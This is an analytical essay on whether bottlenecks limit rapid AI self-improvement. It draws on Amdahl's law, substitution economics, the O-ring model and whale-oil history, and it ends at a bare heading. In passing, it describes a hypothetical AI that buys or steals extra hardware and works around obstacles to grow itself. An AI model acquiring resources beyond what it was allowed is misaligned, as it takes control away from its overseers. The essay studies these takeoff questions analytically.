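# Can complex systems with many bottlenecks improve rapidly at large scale?

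## What is the bottleneck argument?

The bottleneck argument is that a system that depends on many different parts can improve only so fast, because improving one part helps only until another part limits the whole system. The problem is familiar to engineers who work on computers and economists who study production. Since about 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have also argued over whether it limits how quickly a machine could improve its own intelligence.

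A computer program can illustrate the mechanism on a small scale. Suppose a program takes ten seconds to run. The processor calculates for six seconds and waits for data from memory for the other four. A processor twice as fast cuts the calculating time to three seconds and the total to seven. A processor a thousand times as fast cuts the total to just over four seconds, but no processor can bring it below four unless the wait for memory also gets shorter.

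The processor and memory are modules, which are distinguishable parts, steps or tasks of a larger system. The computer is a heterogeneous system because its modules differ in kind, and learning how to make arithmetic circuits faster does not by itself make memory faster. After the new processor is installed, memory is the bottleneck, the module whose slow performance currently limits the whole system. The old processor had limited the computer more than memory did, so the bottleneck moves as the system improves.

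Calculation and data are complements, meaning that a program needs both. Substitutes are inputs that can replace each other. The same two inputs can be partly complements and partly substitutes. For example, if fetching a stored result takes too long, a programmer can have the processor recalculate it, which replaces scarce memory access with plentiful calculation. This substitution is limited because the processor still needs some data to start from.

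### From a programmer's day to a mind

The argument about whole minds comes from *Why AI may not foom*, a post by John Maxwell (2013) on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself in a sudden rush. LessWrong's reference page *AI Takeoff* (2020) calls this a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, days or months. A soft takeoff takes years or decades. Maxwell thought there was a decent chance of a soft takeoff, partly because of bottlenecks.

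The post's example is a programmer adding a feature to existing code. The programmer has to choose the feature, recall how the existing code works, think of ways to write the new part, compare them, write the code, test it, and trace and repair each bug. If looking through code takes 5 per cent of the working time, a tool that made this instant would speed the programmer up by only about 5 per cent. Maxwell links this to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the share of time a step takes limits the gain from speeding it up.

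Maxwell had in mind a team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s the team built computer tools and meant to use them to build better ones. It showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to computer professionals in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already debated what went wrong, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky blamed weak recursion, meaning that too little of what the team produced fed back into its ability to produce more. Maxwell sided with Yudkowsky and proposed that bottlenecks made the feedback weak, because better tools sped up too few of the steps.

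Maxwell then applies this argument to minds. If intelligence is a process of many different modules, with the computation spread fairly evenly over them, then upgrading one module does little for the whole. Improving intelligence by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would require radical improvement in almost all the modules, and a few troublesome ones would be enough to hold back the rest. Maxwell, who claims to be "basically clueless about neuroscience", presents this only as a conditional and offers no evidence that minds are like this.

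Laid out in full, the argument has five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. The system has many modules, and none accounts for most of the work. How much this limits progress is partly arithmetic: how much does speeding up some modules speed up the whole?
2. The modules are unlike in kind, so an improvement to one does not carry over to the others. For AI, this comes down to whether a model really is a system of many unlike modules.
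3. The whole needs every module. The premise weakens if the system can replace a slow module or use less of it.
4. Designers have to improve the modules separately. If so, having more modules, or more links between them, ought to slow improvement down.
5. Some modules are stubborn. The records to check are those of complex technologies, of economies with slow sectors, and of AI research that already uses AI.

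The bottleneck argument uses all five premises when it is applied to how automation could affect economic growth, or to when bottlenecks would stop AI from speeding up AI research. Without the fifth premise, it implies that progress takes a lot of work, but not that progress stops. Without the third, designers can get around a module that is hard to improve.

Elsewhere in the same post, Maxwell describes intelligence as the product of processing speed, the amount of brain given over to abstract thought, the density of neurons, the connections per neuron, the habit of deliberate thinking, and the quality of the mental algorithms. This doesn't fit these premises, because raising any one factor in a product by 20 per cent raises the whole by 20 per cent, whatever the other factors are, so there are no bottlenecks. The two accounts can be reconciled, because processing speed is a property that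 all the modules share. Faster hardware speeds up every module at once, so the fourth premise doesn't apply to it. Whether the bottleneck argument applies to an improvement therefore depends largely on what one counts as a part.

### Hanson's cities and Yudkowsky's reinvestment

Hanson had made a related claim three years earlier, in a mock-serious post about cities. He cites an estimate that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and he thinks its value lies mainly in how the city is organised, because people want to be near the other people they expect to meet there. That organisation mostly dates from the age of horses and typewriters, and nobody understands in any depth why it works. Yet nobody fears that some genius will discover the deep theory of cities, build a vastly better city and use the proceeds to rule the world. Hanson's explanation is that there is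 no such theory to find, and that cities work well mostly through "getting lots of details right". He says minds are also full of parts that depend intricately on each other, and that they too improve best gradually, because nobody ever knows enough to manage a vast redesign.

Hanson's argument differs from Maxwell's. Maxwell's bottleneck would exist even if engineers could upgrade each module without affecting any other, because the slow modules would still take up their share of the time. Hanson is concerned with coupling, the number of other modules that a change to one module affects. He thinks starting from scratch doesn't solve the problem either, because it may make changes easier, but the builder still has to know which changes are good. An earlier LessWrong post, *The greater a technology's complexity, the more slowly it improves?*, cited Hanson's passage alongside MIT research that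 appeared to support it. One reader asked how far designers could reduce the slowdown by keeping the modules well separated, which is a fair question about Hanson's argument but has little bearing on Maxwell's.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the return on cognitive reinvestment as the key quantity. This is how much better a mind becomes when it uses its own mental labour, or computing power it has acquired, to make itself larger, faster or better designed. He borrows the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. The counterpart for minds is a "fizzle", in which each round of self-improvement yields less than the last and the total soon levels off. If k is slightly above 1, there is steady exponential growth, like that of the world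 economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this expectation to Hanson, but notes that Hanson has not confirmed it. If k is far above 1, there is an explosion.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if better brains had become much harder to find. Humans have also never been able to put the gains from farming or science into bigger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent. Maxwell's post answers the evolutionary evidence by arguing that evolution could work on brain size, neuron density and much else besides software, whereas an AI whose keepers deny it extra hardware can improve only its software. The disagreement is therefore partly about access to more or faster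 hardware, which is the clearest example of an upgrade that helps many modules at once, and which Yudkowsky's AI can buy or steal.

One detail of Yudkowsky's nuclear example supports the bottleneck argument. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The level would have doubled every tenth of a second if the neutrons that fission releases immediately had been enough by themselves to reach that k. But about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction could not grow without them, so this small fraction set the pace. Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing by analogy, and he notes an important difference. Uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out, but a rational agent that meets an obstacle will try to overcome it, go round it or rearrange its activities so that the obstacle matters less.

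### Two replies from the economy

A commenter under Maxwell's post made two replies that people have repeated in various forms ever since. The first is that the economy is also a complicated, heterogeneous process, yet it has grown by orders of magnitude.

The second reply explains how that could happen. The more a material or component holds back production, the more money people can earn by finding a way around it. They use less of it, find a new way to make it, or switch to something else, as when mineral oil replaced whale oil. And if every process except one has improved radically, people have far more tools and resources for improving the last one.

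The counterexample works against the claim that heterogeneous systems *cannot* improve a great deal. But Maxwell claims only that improving them gets harder, which is compatible with an economy that took centuries to grow. An economy can also grow by adding workers, machines and land, which is different from getting more out of a fixed set of parts. The second reply goes deeper because it challenges the third and fifth premises directly, but it depends on a substitute existing, as mineral oil did for whale oil. A high price makes people search for a substitute but doesn't guarantee that they find one. The commenter says that expensive components can give way to cheaper ones "often enough". Whether they do is an empirical question, and what was true of whale oil may not hold for the parts of a mind.

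### Three meanings of "rapid"

People who disagree about bottlenecks sometimes mean different things by "rapid". It can mean a large total gain over any length of time, a high and steady growth rate, or a growth rate that keeps rising. Most believers in an intelligence explosion have the third meaning in mind.

Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a given growth rate, helps to keep these apart, and Maxwell's post supplies an example. Imagine an AI that draws level with all the world's AI researchers in 2080, which was the LessWrong community's median date in 2011 for the "singularity", and pretend that AI research began in 2000. The AI's software then embodies 80 years of research, and the AI adds one more year's worth each year. That is growth of 1/80, or 1.25 per cent a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.0125, about 56 years. (Maxwell says 58, which is what one gets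 from the rule of thumb of dividing 72 by the percentage.)

The figure deserves little weight as a forecast because, as another commenter objected, it depends entirely on the starting year. If we count from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, the doubling time becomes 86 years. The figure is still a good illustration. At 1.25 per cent a year, a quantity grows a hundredfold in about 370 years, which is a large total gain at a rate that few people would call rapid. A quantity that doubles every year grows that much in under seven years. If the first doubling takes 56 years and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit within 112 years. No physical system could keep that up, but a few such doublings would look like an explosion.

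Maxwell also gives a condition for when growth accelerates rather than staying steady. Maxwell sorts the possible improvements by value for effort, best first, and groups them into tiers that each double the software's quality. An AI that is twice as good does twice as much research in a year, so if each tier is twice as hard as the last, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If difficulty less than doubles from tier to tier, growth speeds up, and if it more than doubles, growth slows down.

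Modules that are hard to improve can make the later tiers harder to reach. If the system needs a module that nobody can improve at all, that module limits the total gain. If the module improves slowly, the total gain can be any size, but in the long run the whole system can improve no faster than the module does. For growth to accelerate, each new bottleneck must also be overcome faster than the last. The commenter's "orders of magnitude" describes a total gain with no time period, so the example of the economy, as first stated, answers only the doubt about large gains.

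## How much does speeding up some modules speed up the whole?

The arithmetic behind the bottleneck argument's first premise goes back to Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) defended the single fast processor against engineers who thought that computers could advance much further only by linking many processors together. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs went on housekeeping, the management of data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential, meaning that each step had to wait for the one before, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. This would limit a computer to five to seven times the speed of one processor, however many processors it had.

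The paper contains no equations, but the formula takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a job passes through n modules one after another, and module i takes a share sᵢ of the total time at the start. The shares add up to 1. If engineers make module i run Aᵢ times as fast, it takes sᵢ/Aᵢ instead of sᵢ. The new total time is the sum of these terms, and the speedup of the whole is the old total, 1, divided by the new one:

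speedup = 1 / (s₁/A₁ + s₂/A₂ + … + sₙ/Aₙ)

Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, derives this version for any number of modules and points out that it is a weighted harmonic mean of their speedups, which is the reciprocal of the weighted average of their reciprocals. A harmonic mean depends strongly on its lowest values and hardly at all on its highest.

In a system of 20 modules that each take 5 per cent of the time, making one module infinitely fast makes the whole run 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as fast. Making 17 of them infinitely fast leaves 15 per cent of the time, so the speedup is about 6.7. Making 19 modules 1,000 times faster and leaving the last one unchanged cuts the total time to 0.05 + 0.95/1,000 of the original, a speedup of about 19.6. Doubling the speed of all 20 doubles the speed of the whole, as does making ten of them infinitely fast.

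These figures support Maxwell's claim that improvement by orders of magnitude requires work on almost all the modules. A tenfold gain is possible if one module stays the same, but not if three do. A hundredfold gain requires improving every module, because even if 19 took no time, the last would still have to become five times faster.

This result depends on the total time being the sum of the modules' times. If the 20 modules were instead independent programs in a benchmark suite, Nematallah would summarise their speeds with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes the 20th root. Making one program 1,000 times faster would then raise the score by 41 per cent. In the sequential system, the same improvement to one module speeds up the whole by only 5 per cent.

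### When the modules keep improving

Amdahl's law compares a system before and after a single round of improvement. If the modules improve year after year, with module i's speed growing at a continuous rate gᵢ, then its time shrinks as sᵢe^(−gᵢt). Adding up these times and working out how fast the total shrinks gives the growth rate of the whole, G:

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here wᵢ is module i's current share of the time. The whole improves at rate G, the average of the module rates gᵢ weighted by these shares. Each share grows at the rate G − gᵢ, so it rises for any module that improves more slowly than the whole and falls for any that improves faster. Over time the slowest module takes up a growing share of the time, and G falls towards that module's rate.

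Suppose 19 of the 20 modules improve at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a year and the last at 5 per cent. A continuous rate of 40 per cent multiplies a module's speed by about 1.49 every year.

| Years | Slow module's share of the time | Growth rate of the whole | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 38% a year | 1 |
| 4 | 18% | 34% a year | 4.3 |
| 8.4 | 50% | 22.5% a year | 15 |
| 20 | 98% | 5.6% a year | 53 |

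The slow module accounts for half the total time after about 8.4 years (ln 19 / 0.35). Someone measuring progress over the first four years would see little sign of the coming slowdown. In the long run the speedup approaches 20 × e^(0.05t), so all the progress in the other 19 modules amounts to a one-off factor of 20 on top of the slow module's own speedup.

If every module improves at a constant rate, the growth rate of the whole can never rise. It falls each year by the variance of the module rates, weighted by each module's share of the time, and stays level only if all the rates are equal. The whole can therefore accelerate only if some modules' rates of improvement rise, eventually including the slowest module's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same drift toward the slowest parts in a model of AI research, where tasks that only humans can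 do take a growing share of the effective cost.

Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, made a calculation of this kind for processors and memory. They assumed that processors were improving by 80 per cent a year and memory chips by 7 per cent. Computers avoid most requests to main memory by keeping data in a cache, a small, fast store that they assumed would keep pace with the processor. They also assumed that 1 per cent of requests would always have to go to main memory because the program had never used that data before. The average request would then take 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. Because about one instruction in five refers to memory, they estimated that once the average request took more than five cycles, a faster processor would make no difference. But they said their prediction was "probably wrong too", because earlier forecasts of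 a halt had rested on unstated assumptions that later events overturned.

### Moving effort to the slowest module

Developers usually respond as a bottleneck grows, and assuming a fixed rate for each module ignores that response. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) collects cases from two centuries of industry in which an improvement to one part of a process drew effort to the part that now lagged. In eighteenth-century cotton-making, the flying shuttle sped up weaving until spinning could not keep up. Better spinning machines then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, which led to the power loom. In the 1890s, bicycle makers found a tool that shaped the outside of a wheel hub faster than their drills could bore the inside, so they adopted an oil-cooled drill that gunmakers already used for barrels.

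Suppose one team can improve any one module at 40 per cent a year. If the system has 20 equal modules and only one team, the team does best by always working on the module that currently takes the most time. Each module then improves at 2 per cent a year on average, and so does the whole. With 20 teams, the whole improves at 40 per cent a year. More generally, if a unit of effort adds δ to a module's growth rate and the developers have E units to spread over n equally difficult modules, the whole grows at δE/n, so it needs n times the effort of a single module to improve at the same rate.

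Having more modules therefore increases the work needed to speed up the system, but doesn't limit how fast it can become. One team would need about 230 years to make the 20-module system a hundred times faster, and 20 teams would need under 12. The distinction between more work and a fixed limit may hardly matter to a developer with a small budget, but it matters a great deal for estimating what a very large research effort could do.

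Economists have a version of the same result. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviews models in which progress depends on the number of researchers per product line, so an economy with twice as many lines needs twice as many researchers to progress at the same rate. If the number of lines grows faster than the number of researchers, the rate of progress within each line falls towards zero. An engineered system could slow down in the same way if each new version had more modules than the last. The models also assume that a fixed number of researchers can raise a line's productivity by the same percentage indefinitely. Jones shows that under a weaker assumption about how much past discoveries help later research, steady growth needs ever more researchers.

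The scarce resource can be chip area instead of researchers. *Multi-Amdahl* (2011) analyses a chip whose designers divide its area among accelerators. Each accelerator is a circuit that runs one part of a program efficiently, and adding more kinds leaves less area for each. In the simplest case, where accelerators run the whole program, 20 equal accelerators that are each 100 times as efficient as a general-purpose processor make the program only 100/20, or 5, times as fast.

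Modules are rarely equally difficult to improve, and moving effort between them helps most when their difficulty differs. Suppose one module is eight times as hard to improve as the others, so that one team improves it by only 5 per cent a year. One team on each module gives the growth rates in the table, with growth of the whole slowing towards 5 per cent. If the same 20 teams are instead divided so that all the modules improve at the same rate, nearly six work on the slow module and the other 14 share the remaining 19. The whole then improves at about 30 per cent a year for as long as the difficulties stay the same. This assumes that six teams on one module achieve six times as much as one, which is generous, since they may duplicate work or get in each other's way.

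Rosenberg admits that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and the ones here are mostly cases in which someone found a solution. Amdahl gave a reason to expect the remaining bottlenecks to be harder than average: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." He also noted that engineers had overcome each obstacle so far. A module that nobody can improve would still limit the overall speedup. If it initially takes 5 per cent of the total time, the whole system can become at most 20 times faster.

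### What the law assumes

Amdahl's formula follows from adding up times, so it holds for any job that meets its conditions, and mistakes come from applying it to jobs that don't.

Amdahl's law assumes that the system does the same work before and after the improvement. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, argues that this no longer describes computing for AI, where developers use additional computing power to get better results as well as faster ones. The amount of work may also change even when the input and the answer stay the same. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the law applies only if the sequential and parallel versions of a program carry out the same total number of steps, which is hard to arrange for a class of commonly used algorithms.

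The law also assumes that each job uses each module as much as it did before. Wulf and McKee made this assumption when they held the share of requests that miss the cache at 1 per cent. *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a critique of their paper, calls this the main error, because designers can reduce the number of misses. If the system can use a slow module less, or replace it, that module's share of the time need not grow as the formula predicts.

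Finally, the law assumes that the modules stay the same and run one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses the formula to warn against expecting too much from AI that generates hardware designs. If generating a design takes 20 per cent of the total time, doing it 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster, and even instant generation would make it only 1.25 times faster. But the paper also observes that real workflows are not serial, because teams can begin one stage before another ends.

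A climate model shows how overlap can save time. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, simulated the atmosphere, land, ocean and carbon cycle together on some of the world's largest computers. They describe a "flat performance profile", in which no component dominates the running time, and they call optimising such a model painstaking because each part needs its own treatment. The ocean changes slowly and exchanges data with the atmosphere only once every ten simulated minutes, so they could run it on general-purpose processors that would otherwise have been nearly idle, while graphics processors handled the atmosphere and land, adding almost nothing to the total running time by including the ocean.

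When two modules run side by side, the total time is the longer of their two times rather than the sum. Overlap can therefore remove the faster module's share of the total, but then speeding up anything except the slowest module gains nothing. In the climate model, speeding up the ocean module could even do harm, because the two kinds of processor shared one power supply and giving the ocean too many resources slowed the atmosphere down.

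### Gustafson's larger problems

By the 1980s many people took Amdahl's law to mean that machines with hundreds of processors would disappoint. In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could write a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on one processor. Denning (1988) explains in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that a 200-fold limit amounts to assuming that at least half a per cent of any practical program is sequential.

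A group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States passed the limit with a machine of 1,024 processors. One of its members, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that Amdahl's reasoning held the wrong thing fixed. People who get a more powerful computer seldom run the old problem in less time. They run a larger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, in about the same time. In the simulations at Sandia, the parallel work grew with the problem while the sequential work, such as loading the program, hardly grew at all. If s′ and p′ are the sequential and parallel shares of the time on the new machine, and N is the number of processors, Gustafson's formula is

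scaled speedup = s′ + p′N

In the 20-module system, making 19 modules 1,000 times faster speeds up the original job 19.6 times. The faster system could instead do a larger job in the time the original job used to take, with the slow module working for 5 per cent of that time, as before, and the fast ones for 95 per cent. The old system would have needed 0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000, or about 950, times as long to do this larger job.

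Both figures are correct. On the old system, the slow module would have taken only about 0.005 per cent of the time for the larger job, and Amdahl's formula also gives 950 for that share. Lu expresses Gustafson's law as Amdahl's law with a parallel share that rises with the size of the machine. Denning had already noted that both results follow from Amdahl's law under different assumptions about problem size.

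The Sandia results also include speedups for problems of fixed size, the case Amdahl considered. *Development of parallel methods for a 1024-processor hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) reports that the machine ran three scientific programs 502 to 637 times as fast as a single processor when the problem size stayed fixed, and 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast when the problem grew with the machine. By Amdahl's formula, the fixed-size speedups imply that no more than about 0.1 per cent of the work was effectively sequential, whereas Amdahl had expected at least 13 per cent. He was therefore far too pessimistic about how small the sequential part of a useful program could be, and its small size mattered as much as the change in problem size.

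Gustafson's reply works when users value a larger job and the larger job needs little extra from the slow module, but either condition can fail. A system that does 950 times as much work need not be 950 times as useful, and someone who needs the original answer sooner still gets only a 19.6-fold speedup. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) similarly argues that using more AI agents can get people through more routine problems in the same time, but does not shorten the part of a single problem that needs human thought. The same limit applies to self-improvement if each version of a system has to be finished before work on the next can start, because every round then includes a wait for the slow module.

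Denning adds some technical limits. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a problem twice as large needs four times as many processors to finish in the same time. Some problems also don't divide evenly. A program that looks for outlines in a picture can give each processor a piece of the picture. But when it joins the outlines into larger shapes, the processors whose pieces contain few outlines have little to do.

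Gustafson's reply is only partly right for the climate model. Refining the grid from 10 kilometres to 1.25 kilometres multiplies the number of cells by 64. Klocke and colleagues found that, with 64 times as many chips and time steps of the same length, the model kept about 90 per cent of its efficiency, much as Gustafson would have predicted. But a finer grid also needs shorter time steps, 10 seconds for the atmosphere instead of 75, and the model has to compute them one after another. Even with 64 times as many chips, simulating a day on the finer grid would take about eight times as long as on the coarser one.

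## What changes when a slow module can be replaced or used less?

Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs a fixed amount of each module. Economists relax this assumption with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much a system shifts from one input to another when one becomes cheaper or faster relative to the other. Suppose calculation becomes twice as fast relative to fetching data from memory. If σ is 0, programs keep using the two in the same proportion. If σ is 1, they use twice as much calculation per fetch, and if σ is 2, four times as much. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

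Take a system with one resource, such as a team's working hours, that its managers can move freely among tasks. Task i takes a share sᵢ of the hours at the start, and each hour spent on it then becomes Aᵢ times as productive. If σ is the same for every pair of tasks and never changes, and the managers divide the hours so as to get the most output, then

overall gain = (Σ sᵢ·Aᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

where Σ means adding up over all the tasks. The best division gives each task hours in proportion to sᵢ·Aᵢ^(σ−1).

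At σ = 0 the formula becomes 1/(Σ sᵢ/Aᵢ), which is Amdahl's law. At σ = 2 it is the ordinary weighted average of the improvements. At σ = 1 the outer exponent is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches a weighted product, A₁^s₁ × A₂^s₂ × … × Aₙ^sₙ.

The value of σ makes a large difference. In the table, tasks taking 90 per cent of the hours improve, while a slow task taking the other 10 per cent does not.

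| σ | Gain if the 90% improves 1,000-fold | Slow task's share of the hours afterwards | Gain if the 90% improves a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 99% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 78% | 98 |
| 1 | 501 | 10% | about 251,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 0.01% | about 900,000 |

In the first two rows, another thousandfold improvement in the fast tasks adds little, because the gain is close to a ceiling. When σ is below 1, the exponent σ − 1 is negative, so the terms for the fast tasks shrink towards zero as those tasks improve. Only the slow task's term, its share s, remains. The gain therefore approaches s^(1/(σ−1)), or

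ceiling = s^(−1/(1−σ))

If a module that never improves takes 10 per cent of the time (s), the whole system can gain at most 10-fold under Amdahl's law (σ = 0) and 100-fold at σ = 0.5. If the module takes 5 per cent, the limits are 20-fold and 400-fold.

At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, because the gain is A^(1−s), which keeps growing as A does. The system still needs some of the slow task, but it can produce any amount of output with the original quantity by using more of everything else. Above σ = 1, the system could do without the slow task. In this example, the ceiling stops being a practical limit before σ reaches 1, since at σ = 0.9 it is already a ten-billion-fold gain.

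Substitution also changes how quickly a bottleneck develops. In the earlier example of 20 equal modules, 19 improved at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a year and one at 5 per cent. Under Amdahl's law, the slow module took up half the time after 8.4 years (ln 19 / 0.35). At σ = 0.5, the modules' shares of the time shift half as fast, so the slow module reaches half after 16.8 years (ln 19 / 0.175). At σ = 1, the shares never change, so the whole system keeps growing at about 38 per cent a year. When σ is above 1, the system's growth speeds up towards 40 per cent a year, even though no module improves faster.

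These results assume that the resource can move freely between tasks. In a computer program, the time a faster module saves is automatically available for the rest of the run. Specialists and single-purpose circuits are harder to reassign. If every hour stays with its original task, the thousandfold improvement in the table yields a gain of 9.9 at σ = 0.5, instead of 61. At σ = 0 it yields no gain, because the slow task still produces no more than before.

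### Factors that multiply

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Kremer gives each task a quality q, the average fraction of the product's full value that survives the worker's performance of that task. Someone who does the job perfectly 95 per cent of the time and wrecks the product the other 5 per cent has a q of 0.95. Leaving out capital, the expected output of a process with n tasks is

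output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is output per worker when nobody makes mistakes. Kremer assumes that a firm cannot make up for poor quality with numbers, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

If any worker's q is zero, there is no output, however good the other workers are. But equal gains in all the tasks compound. Raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 in each of 20 tasks, an improvement of about 4 per cent per task, raises the product's average value from 36 to 82 per cent of its full value, which multiplies output by 2.3. Each gain also raises the value of the others. An extra point of quality in the last task is worth 2.2 times as much when the other 19 are at 0.99 as when they are at 0.95.

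The same effect works in reverse. If quality halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75 per cent. These bottlenecks also cut the reward for better work in every other task by 75 per cent, so workers there have less reason to train, and quality drops further.

Maxwell's factors behind intelligence, from processing speed to mental algorithms, are also multiplied together. *Why AI may not foom* uses this to explain why human evolution seems not to have met diminishing returns. It argues that a 20 per cent increase in processing speed does more for a mind that is already clever. The absolute gain is larger for such a mind, but the proportional gain is the same.

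If intelligence is the product of several factors, how easy it is to raise depends on how many of them a designer can change. Raising six factors by 20 per cent each triples their product. To raise the product a hundredfold, a designer who can change all six has to make each one only 2.2 times as large, but a designer who can change just one has to make it 100 times as large. Maxwell's AI is in roughly the second position, because it can work only on its software.

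The possible gain also depends on whether the factors have a maximum. Processing speed has no obvious maximum within reach, but Kremer's q cannot exceed 1. If 20 parts of a mind are more like quality checks, each already right 95 per cent of the time, perfecting one improves the result by about 5 per cent, and perfecting all 20 multiplies it by only 2.8.

The gain from improving several factors also depends on their exponents. Kremer's basic model gives every quality an exponent of 1, so doubling six factors would multiply the whole by 64. In the weighted product at σ = 1, the exponents add up to 1, so doubling all six only doubles the whole. Kremer also considers a version with even smaller exponents, in which doubling every factor less than doubles output. He says that which version fits is an empirical question and that the answer presumably differs between industries. Maxwell suggests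 only that the factors "may multiply together" and doesn't estimate the exponents. Even if the factors do multiply, that alone doesn't show that intelligence is easy to raise.

Engineers can weaken the O-ring effect with backups. Kremer's example is an aeroplane with a second pilot who takes over if the first fails. If each of two workers fails 5 per cent of the time, independently, and either can do the job alone, both fail only 0.25 per cent of the time. Giving all 20 tasks a backup would raise the expected value of the product from 36 to 95 per cent of its maximum. This requires twice as many workers, and a backup doesn't help if the same fault disables both workers on a task.

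### What happened to whale oil

The commenter who answered Maxwell cited whale oil as a bottleneck that people got around because its high price rewarded them for doing so. *Product Markets*, by the historians Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), traces what happened in the United States. It supports the commenter's mechanism but differs from most of the commenter's story.

In the first half of the nineteenth century, Americans burned whale oil in lamps and greased machines with it. Sperm oil, from the sperm whale, was the best grade. As cities and cotton mills grew, demand outgrew what the fleet could supply, and the inflation-adjusted price of sperm oil rose from about $27 a barrel in the late 1830s to $45 in the early 1850s. Running out of whales was not the main reason for the rise. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter estimate in *Natural Resources* (1997) that whalers of all nations killed between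 8 and 18 per cent of the original stock of sperm whales over the century.

Whale oil lost much of its market share to other products before petroleum was widely available. In 1850 the whale fishery supplied 69 per cent, by value, of the main lighting and lubricating products sold in America. By 1860, when the Pennsylvania oil industry had barely begun, it supplied 18 per cent. Gas made from coal had taken over much of city lighting, and people also burned improved lard oil, kerosene distilled from coal, and camphene, a turpentine product that gave a bright light but sometimes exploded. In 1851 a whaling trade paper blamed the high price of whale oil, which "has forced many substitutes into the market". Petroleum then replaced the whale oil still used in lamps within a few years. In its first six years the petroleum industry produced more crude oil than all the whale and sperm oil that Americans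 landed between 1816 and 1905.

Price was only one of the causes. The first American gas company, in Baltimore, had laid only two miles of pipe after 20 years in business. In 1846, Congress cut the tariff on a suitable kind of British coal from $1.75 to $0.40 a ton. Gas companies switched to that coal, and gas became cheap.

Whale oil was harder to replace in machines than in lamps. Neither coal oil nor petroleum was a good enough lubricant alone, and the best mixtures contained sperm or whale oil. So the new oils, which were substitutes for whale oil in lamps, were partly complements to it in machines. Davis and colleagues date high-quality lubricants made without whale oil to the mid-1880s, about 25 years after the first Pennsylvania well.

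Even then, some uses of sperm oil remained. In the twentieth century, manufacturers put it into lubricants for engines that work under extreme pressure, and the worldwide catch of sperm whales rose to about three times its nineteenth-century peak. In *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, Messinger and Trembath dispute the claim that whaling bans forced industry to find replacements, noting that lubricant chemists announced satisfactory ones at a meeting in 1971, a year before the United States passed its law protecting marine mammals. But the dates are so close that the chemists may well have been preparing for a ban, and one contribution to the meeting included a warning that few replacements matched all of sperm oil's qualities.

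Whalebone, from the same industry, comes closest to a case where no substitute appeared. Baleen whales filter their food through this strong, flexible material, and nineteenth-century manufacturers used it for corsets and many other products. Its inflation-adjusted price rose more than sixtyfold, from $0.08 a pound in the late 1810s to $5.15 in the early 1890s. Buyers may have had other materials, but none good enough to stop the rise over some seventy years. Despite the higher price, the amount American whalers landed fell from about 3.4 million pounds a year in the early 1850s to a tenth of that in the early 1890s.

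Davis and colleagues attribute the rise in the price of whalebone mainly to a smaller whaling fleet, which had shrunk because people no longer wanted whale oil. Whalers had landed oil and bone together, so replacing the oil made the bone scarce. Getting around one bottleneck had created a shortage elsewhere. The shortage had little effect on the economy, which could manage with fewer corsets, but it would have done more harm to a system that could not do without the scarce part.

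High prices also may not bring a remedy when no firm can sell one. Kremer's examples are poor policing, unreliable electricity and bad roads, which markets may not fix. Firms sometimes get around such weaknesses by doing the work themselves. In Russia, McDonald's could neither buy good enough beef locally nor get permission to import it, so it arranged its own beef production. But a firm that takes on more stages of production has more places where something can go wrong, and trade restrictions can rule out otherwise easy workarounds.

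### Substitution takes time

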